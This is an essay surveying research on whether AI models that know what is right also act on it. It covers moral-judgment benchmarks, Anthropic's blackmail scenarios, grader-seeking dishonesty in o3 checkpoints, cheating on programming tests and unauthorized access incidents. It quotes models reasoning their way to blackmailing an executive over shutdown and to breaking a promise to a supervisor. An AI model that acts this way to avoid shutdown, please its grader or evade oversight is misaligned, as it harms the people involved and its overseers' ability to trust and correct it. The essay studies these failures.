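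A rough calculation shows why Soares might want more than human-level judgment. Suppose a model wrongly rates one terrible plan in a million as excellent. An assistant that compares three plans will almost never encounter one. An optimizer that searches ten billion will encounter about 10,000, and if even one scores higher than every good plan, the optimizer will choose it. Barnett thought this standard unreasonable, since Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building had seemed to ask only for the judgments the user would make. He has a point about the essay, but Soares's standard makes sense for a very strong optimizer.

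Bensinger argued that preferences should be harder to instill than beliefs. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because they make it worse at predicting and planning, but an AI with the wrong preferences may predict and plan as well as ever. One reader replied that training also corrects whatever the developers decide to penalize. If half the training examples reward the right moral choice, a model that chooses wrongly will be penalized as surely as one that gets its facts wrong.

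Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that is supposed to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Its actual goal might be to calculate digits of pi, and it might have worked out that making diamonds is the best way to get through training. It would then do exactly what the developers reward, so training would not select against it and the rewards would not show which goal it had. This problem applies to a machine that already has a goal of its own and knows that it is in training, so the disagreement is partly about how early in its development a model could meet both conditions.

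Bensinger also dismissed the idea that a program could simply ask GPT-4 what is good, arguing that it could equally dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Another reader found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and knows nothing about its situation, while a language model could be part of the system and have access to everything the system is considering. Still, the comparison shows that a source of good moral advice is of little use until something makes the machine follow it.

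Some readers questioned whether the distinction between predicting and preferring was clear enough to support the argument. They asked what evidence there was that GPT-4 was only predicting people's preferences if it reliably did what people wanted. One answer was that current models did care about people's preferences, in a sense, but not robustly. To care robustly, a model would have to put those preferences above its other aims, apply them correctly in new situations and keep doing so under much stronger optimization. This definition is more useful than most in the thread because it includes conditions that could be tested.

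### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter on the discussion concluded that the parties meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the readers meant what people say when asked what they value or would do. The MIRI researchers meant something like coherent extrapolated volition, the conclusions people would reach after much more thought. Anyone can learn the ordinary kind by asking GPT-4 or a passerby. Working out the extrapolated kind would take new moral ideas, a task the commenter thought was as hard as original science and far beyond GPT-4.

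We can number these senses, as Chalmers recommends. GPT-4 was strong evidence that people could identify human values in sense 1 with a machine's help, but little evidence about human values in sense 2. Both sides could accept these claims, so this part of the dispute was about what "human values" meant.

Barnett partly agreed, but replied that MIRI had also written about more limited machines that would carry out a single important task, such as curing cancer, without harming anyone. Such a machine needs to know what people would obviously object to, but not a complete theory of the good. Yudkowsky had expected that even this would be difficult to communicate. Human values 1 may be enough for such a task, and GPT-4's ability to follow intentions was relevant evidence about it. The two sides still disagreed about how much this mattered, because Soares put the choice of a good target at less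 than a fifth of the problem and thought most of the difficulty was in getting an AI to aim at any chosen target at all.

A year later, Barnett wrote that his language had been careless and that readers had predictably misunderstood him. He restated his claim without MIRI's terms. Around 2015, he argued, many people writing about AI safety had imagined an AI that would follow a slightly mistaken goal rigidly and to the extreme, but language models usually did what the user meant. This version is clearer and easier to check, though it describes only how models behaved at that time, not how more capable ones would behave.

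Bensinger also conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers chose. In the same discussion, he wrote that MIRI had historically worked on making advanced AI easier to analyze and understand, rather than on "machine ethics", because it thought the main difficulty was aiming a superintelligence at any specific goal. He used "machine ethics" to mean the study of which goals are right, although many researchers in that older field had also worked on getting machines to act on those goals.

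### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their argument that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if machines don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect, even if the machines don't hate them. When the host asked why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give us hope, Soares turned to the book's comparison between AI training and human evolution, which underlies the contraception analogy.

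In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might end up with a few humanlike drives, such as an odd form of curiosity. It might even keep people around but alter them to suit itself, much as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. They argue that for people to flourish, a superintelligence would have to care about exactly that, because flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient means to anything else.

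Bensinger's 2013 essay showed that an AI might understand human values without caring about them. The supplement makes the stronger claim that caring about some of them, or about something similar, would also not be enough. That may be true of a machine with complete control over the future, which could replace whatever it found slightly inferior, but it is less clear for a machine that shares the world with people who can object.

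Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a reader would expect the book to be full of evidence for the claim in its title and won't find it. The distinction between knowing and caring needs no experiment, since a single amoralist, someone who knows what is right but doesn't care, is enough to make it intelligible. But the prediction that training will produce machines that don't care is an empirical claim, so it is fair to ask for evidence.

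The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) that safety depends mostly on an AI's motivation to reject "rogue" options, such as escaping human control. This motivation concerns the AI's own actions, and the AI could have it without wanting the same long-term future as people do. He calls such an AI more "virtuous" or "deontological", though its reasons need not resemble a virtuous person's. They only have to produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations that the AI actually faces.

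Machine ethicists use these words, and the proposal resembles the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution. It also shows that "caring about ethics" can mean either caring how the future turns out, as in the supplement, or refusing to do certain things, as in Carlsmith. A machine that reliably refused to seize control would not need perfect values, because people could still correct it. Carlsmith admits that his answer does not deal with every standard concern about relying on such motivations. People still disagree about whether developers can train such a refusal into a machine and whether it would last as the machine became more capable.

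## Tests of moral knowledge and moral conduct in language models

Researchers can now partly test whether a language model that knows what is right will also do it. They can ask the model what it should do, put it in a situation where doing so is inconvenient, and repeat both hundreds of times. The earliest tests, from about 2020, measured only moral judgment. By 2026, researchers were changing models' beliefs about their own training to see whether the models' honesty also changed.

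### Tests of moral judgment

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released one of the first large tests, the ETHICS dataset, in 2020. It has more than 130,000 short examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model reads a description of what someone did and predicts whether people would call it clearly wrong. The language models of the time had some success but made many mistakes. The dataset already mixed the two vocabularies, since its categories came from moral philosophy and its paper was titled *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*.

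A year later, the Allen Institute for AI published Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million human judgments, including some of the ETHICS data. It gave a moral verdict on any action a user typed in. Delphi could take some account of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, but killing a bear to save one's child as okay.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik count Delphi as both machine ethics and alignment, and they report Lamberti and colleagues' criticism of its philosophical basis. Delphi's creators appealed to John Rawls but left out his account of what justice means and requires, which Lamberti and colleagues called a "significant missed opportunity". The creators could reply that they needed only Rawls's method, since they drew on an early paper in which he described how to derive moral principles from people's judgments. But Rawls wanted considered judgments from people who knew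 the relevant facts and had no stake in the case, and a crowd worker's quick verdict on a one-line description is a poor substitute. Delphi is therefore better evidence that a model can predict what Americans call wrong than that it can work out what is wrong. It also only answered questions, so it could not show whether a model would act on its answers.

Even a model's ability to predict people's judgments can be fragile. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied between models. Some of the earlier agreement may have come from familiarity with the original scenarios.

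Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' ethical competence, and found that the tests mainly checked whether a model's verdict matched a human one. To measure more than verdicts, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored six models on five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and noticing missing information. The models generally did better than people without training in ethics on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than those people when the relevant features were buried among irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to *act* in accordance with moral principles, but all five skills they measured are skills of judgment.

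Google DeepMind has also taken up the older term "moral competence". Haas, Bridgers and Manzin, with colleagues there and at several universities, published a paper in Nature in 2026 on how to test for it. They describe three difficulties. The first is the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, not all of them moral, whose importance changes with the context. The third is that people around the world, who disagree about morality, will use the same model. They propose adversarial tests, designed to make a model fail, and tests for positive signs of competence.

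Malle and Scheutz used "moral competence" to mean what ordinary people expect of a social robot, whereas Haas and colleagues want to know what produces a model's good answers. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where their co-author Joshua May works, quotes them as calling proof of competence likely the best evidence for "reliable moral performance at scale". Such evidence would matter if, for example, a hospital wanted a model to help allocate organs for transplant. Even so, Haas and colleagues use the term to mean something closer to understanding morality than to caring about it.

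### Games and stated values

MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to test choices instead of moral judgments. It consists of 134 text adventure games where players choose actions from a list and earn points for achievements. A language model labeled the scenes for harms such as deception, injury and the pursuit of power, so the researchers could count each player's harmful acts. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. Players trained by reinforcement learning to score points often did so by harmful means, while instructing a language model to behave morally reduced the harm.

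Vishwanath and Slavkovik report that MACHIAVELLI has been criticized, much as Delphi was, for lacking a philosophical justification for its definitions of power-seeking and of harm to others' well-being. The games are also imperfect evidence of what a model cares about, because the model may treat them as only games, just as an honest person may rob a bank in a computer game.

In 2025, Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra compared models' stated values with their choices more directly in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They combined 56 values with 12 cultures and 11 social topics. For each combination, a model rated its agreement with the value, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The choices often did not match the ratings, and the size of the mismatch varied between models and situations.

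Both halves of the test consist of answers to questions, and neither answer has any consequences, so this gap is not quite the same as the one between knowing and caring. A mismatch may show only that the model had no settled view, as Ajayi and colleagues' work on incoherent preferences would suggest. Choices can still be informative. In another 2025 study, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues ranked models' values by their choices in dilemmas about AI risk and found that the rankings helped predict how the models responded to harmful requests in a separate test.

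### Blackmail in a simulated company

In a 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave tasks at fictional companies to 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of later work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive up to 96 percent of the time.

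Some models mentioned the ethical problem first. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of one that wrote "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail". The model then argued that its main purpose was to serve American interests, that shutdown would prevent this, and that the stakes were high.

The model seems to have known that blackmail was wrong without caring, but it also called its plan an "ethical gray area". It may have been persuading itself that the blackmail was acceptable, as people also do when they want something. If so, the goal was distorting the model's moral knowledge, rather than that knowledge just failing to influence its conduct. We also can't be sure that the written reasoning produced the action.

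A second problem is that the model may not have believed the story. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in about 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the explanation that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, and suggests that ordinary tests may make a model look better than it is, although the comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference.

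### Which training carried over

Kutasov and colleagues tried to explain and prevent the blackmail. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had no examples of a model using tools such as email. They think that in the unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in such stories.

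One of their experiments supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name presumably doesn't change the model's knowledge of ethics, so something else must have caused the difference, perhaps the character the model was playing.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training is given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

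| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Roughly 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations made surprisingly little difference. For the better examples in the third row, the researchers told the model writing them to think carefully about its role and act openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so Claude Sonnet 4 saw only the more thoughtful answers.

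In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI only has to give good advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no additional training.

The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior, ahead of the models trained on situations like the test. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

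These results give some support to the machine ethicists' hope that teaching a machine to reason about ethics will improve its conduct. But they do not show that the model had lacked moral knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 could surely have told a user that blackmail is wrong before the extra training. The advice examples more likely taught it to apply what it knew, as a matter of character, in situations where it had previously acted as the story suggested.

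Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and showed the AI's reasons through its inner monologue. After training on a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was written to address blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

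Models could have memorized the constitution without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that remembered it best also tended to blackmail less, which they took as a sign that the models had partly adopted its content. This evidence is modest, because seeing more documents could have improved recall and reduced blackmail for different reasons. Two other findings show a gap between knowing the constitution and adopting it. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their scores on open questions about their values. Models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think".

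According to the public summary, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on imitations of the test, so its score is little evidence of how it would behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues are also cautious about the later scores. They do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage it, and they say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic.

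The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which describes how Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure. All ten improved the benchmarks they were aimed at. Training on imitations of the blackmail test also improved the benchmark it was aimed at, so a fixed model's behavior on tests that nobody was trying to improve is more informative than these gains.

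### Honesty that depends on the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that a *grader*, usually automated, scores highly. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two kinds of model act alike, so observers can't tell them apart by their behavior.

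An obvious way to test whether a model is seeking reward is to tell it that its grader wants one thing and its user another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. But models often recognize such a setup as a test. One model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this, so it did the right thing out of the same reward-seeking that the researchers were trying to detect.

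Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and company memos. These documents described what the grader and another authority preferred, but didn't show any AI acting on those preferences. Changing only the belief about the grader gave results that were hard to interpret, because models inferred one authority's preferences from another's. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

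To avoid this, the researchers set the two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader (G) prefers some feature *f* and the other authority (D) prefers its opposite, and trained a second copy to believe the reverse. If R is how often the feature appears in a copy's work, the measure is:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

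A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The researchers first tested the measure on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it did less well with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly toward the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained only capabilities and included no safety training. They began with trivial matters, such as whether the model's code used single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

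The test of honesty used a programming task that the model could complete only with a forbidden tool. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
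| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the late version's odds of breaking its promise by about 68, and the early version's by about two. The late version followed the grader and went against the leadership in both conditions. One late copy wrote while planning, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then made the promise and broke it. This is a clearer example of knowing without caring than the blackmail, since the model did not call deception a gray area.

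The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The model usually broke its promise but could keep it, and mostly did so when it expected honesty to be rewarded. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, showed a similar pattern.

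Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points on one feature of coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned cheating, so these models seem to have learned something more general than particular tricks.

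The o3 results come from one training run, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short, and the honesty task resembled situations in the documents. The method could also stop working if models learn to detect that someone has altered their beliefs. Within these limits, the results are the most direct evidence here that models with the same moral knowledge can behave very differently, depending on what they think their training rewards.

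### Narrow training and hidden reasoning

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a model), gave a less encouraging picture than Kutasov and colleagues had in May. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he reported that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had found that, on their tests, the obvious training method generalized badly and some others did much better, while Lindsey was describing how such efforts had often turned out.

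Events over the summer support his caution. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests because an outside company's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and another at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Both faults appear in the blackmail transcript, although the new incidents did not involve blackmail. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

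Anthropic has published case studies of failures in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Coaching whistleblowers could come from moral concern, so a model may care about ethics and still do things its developers never approved.

Lindsey also warned that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. A model that broke a promise in 2027 might never admit the deception in writing. His team therefore wants to inspect models' internal activity.

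### What would count as evidence of caring

If caring is a matter of how a machine acts across situations, a test of whether a model cares about honesty is useful only if a model that cares would behave differently from one that does not. Most tests of moral judgment fail this requirement because both models would give the same answers.

Some tests of consistency are easy to arrange, such as changing a morally irrelevant detail and checking whether a model stays honest. A model that cares about honesty should pass. Claude Sonnet 4's sensitivity to the AI's name was a failure of this kind. But a model that acted only to get a grader's approval could also be very consistent if the grader was consistent.

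It would be more impressive if a model did the right thing when that required a sacrifice, but it is hard to know what would be a sacrifice for a model. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked higher, so giving up a highly ranked outcome might not be one. Leaving a task unfinished is a better candidate, because training has usually rewarded finishing tasks. The promise in Højmark and colleagues' experiment is therefore a fairly good test, but it remains unclear whether accepting shutdown is a sacrifice for a model.

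Good conduct should also continue when nobody is watching, but researchers can't test this directly because any test involves observing the model. They can at best make the model believe it is unobserved, and a capable model may still suspect a test. This is one reason to design tests in which the model expects the right action to earn less reward, as Højmark and colleagues did. Keeping a promise despite believing that breaking it will earn a higher score is better evidence of good conduct than keeping it when apparently unobserved.

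Internal measurements could help establish what a model believed at the time. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its rewards fell. A model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it, but a similar experiment could help test whether a model cares about keeping its promises. If it kept them as reliably after researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the grader was probably not the reason it kept them.

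A skeptic may say that the word "caring" adds nothing here. If we had a complete description of what a model would do in every possible situation, being told that it also cared, or didn't, would tell us nothing more about its behavior. Malle and Scheutz took a similar view of caring in robots.

The skeptic is right about the complete description, but nobody has one. Researchers have a limited number of tests and want to know what the model will do next, and for this it matters which explanation of the tests they accept. Suppose one model keeps its promises because they are promises, and breaks them 9 percent of the time whatever the grader rewards. Another follows the grader, as the late version of o3 did, and breaks them 9 percent of the time if the grader rewards honesty and 87 percent if it rewards completion. A thousand trials with a grader that rewards honesty would not help to tell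 them apart. With a grader that rewards completion, each promise kept favors the first explanation by a factor of

(1 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.91 / 0.13 = 7

If the trials are independent, two kept promises favor it by a factor of 49. "It cares about promises" and "it cares about the grader" are short names for these two explanations. The skeptic can use longer names but still has to distinguish the explanations, because they make different predictions about what happens when the grader is switched off.

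Names for a model's motivations also have to be precise enough to distinguish them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that reward-seeking is only one of several similar motivations a model might have, each with different risks. A model motivated to score highly on its present task and one motivated to stay in use might both score well today. Only the second would have a reason to accept a low score now in order to survive the next round of training.

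Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a set of course notes on the Nature paper, records a student's doubt that anyone could prove people morally competent by the standard applied to language models. Probably nobody could, but we know a good deal about how people behave when they think they are alone, partly from our own experience, and people do not grow up with a grader scoring millions of their answers. A stricter standard for models is reasonable until researchers know as much about how models' conduct generalizes as we know about people's.

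Moral conduct will be hardest to test in the situations where it matters most. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI that went rogue in it could succeed. Developers cannot safely test a model's motives in such situations, because a failed test could be the disaster they were trying to prevent. They have to rely on how the model behaved in safer situations and on their best explanation of why.
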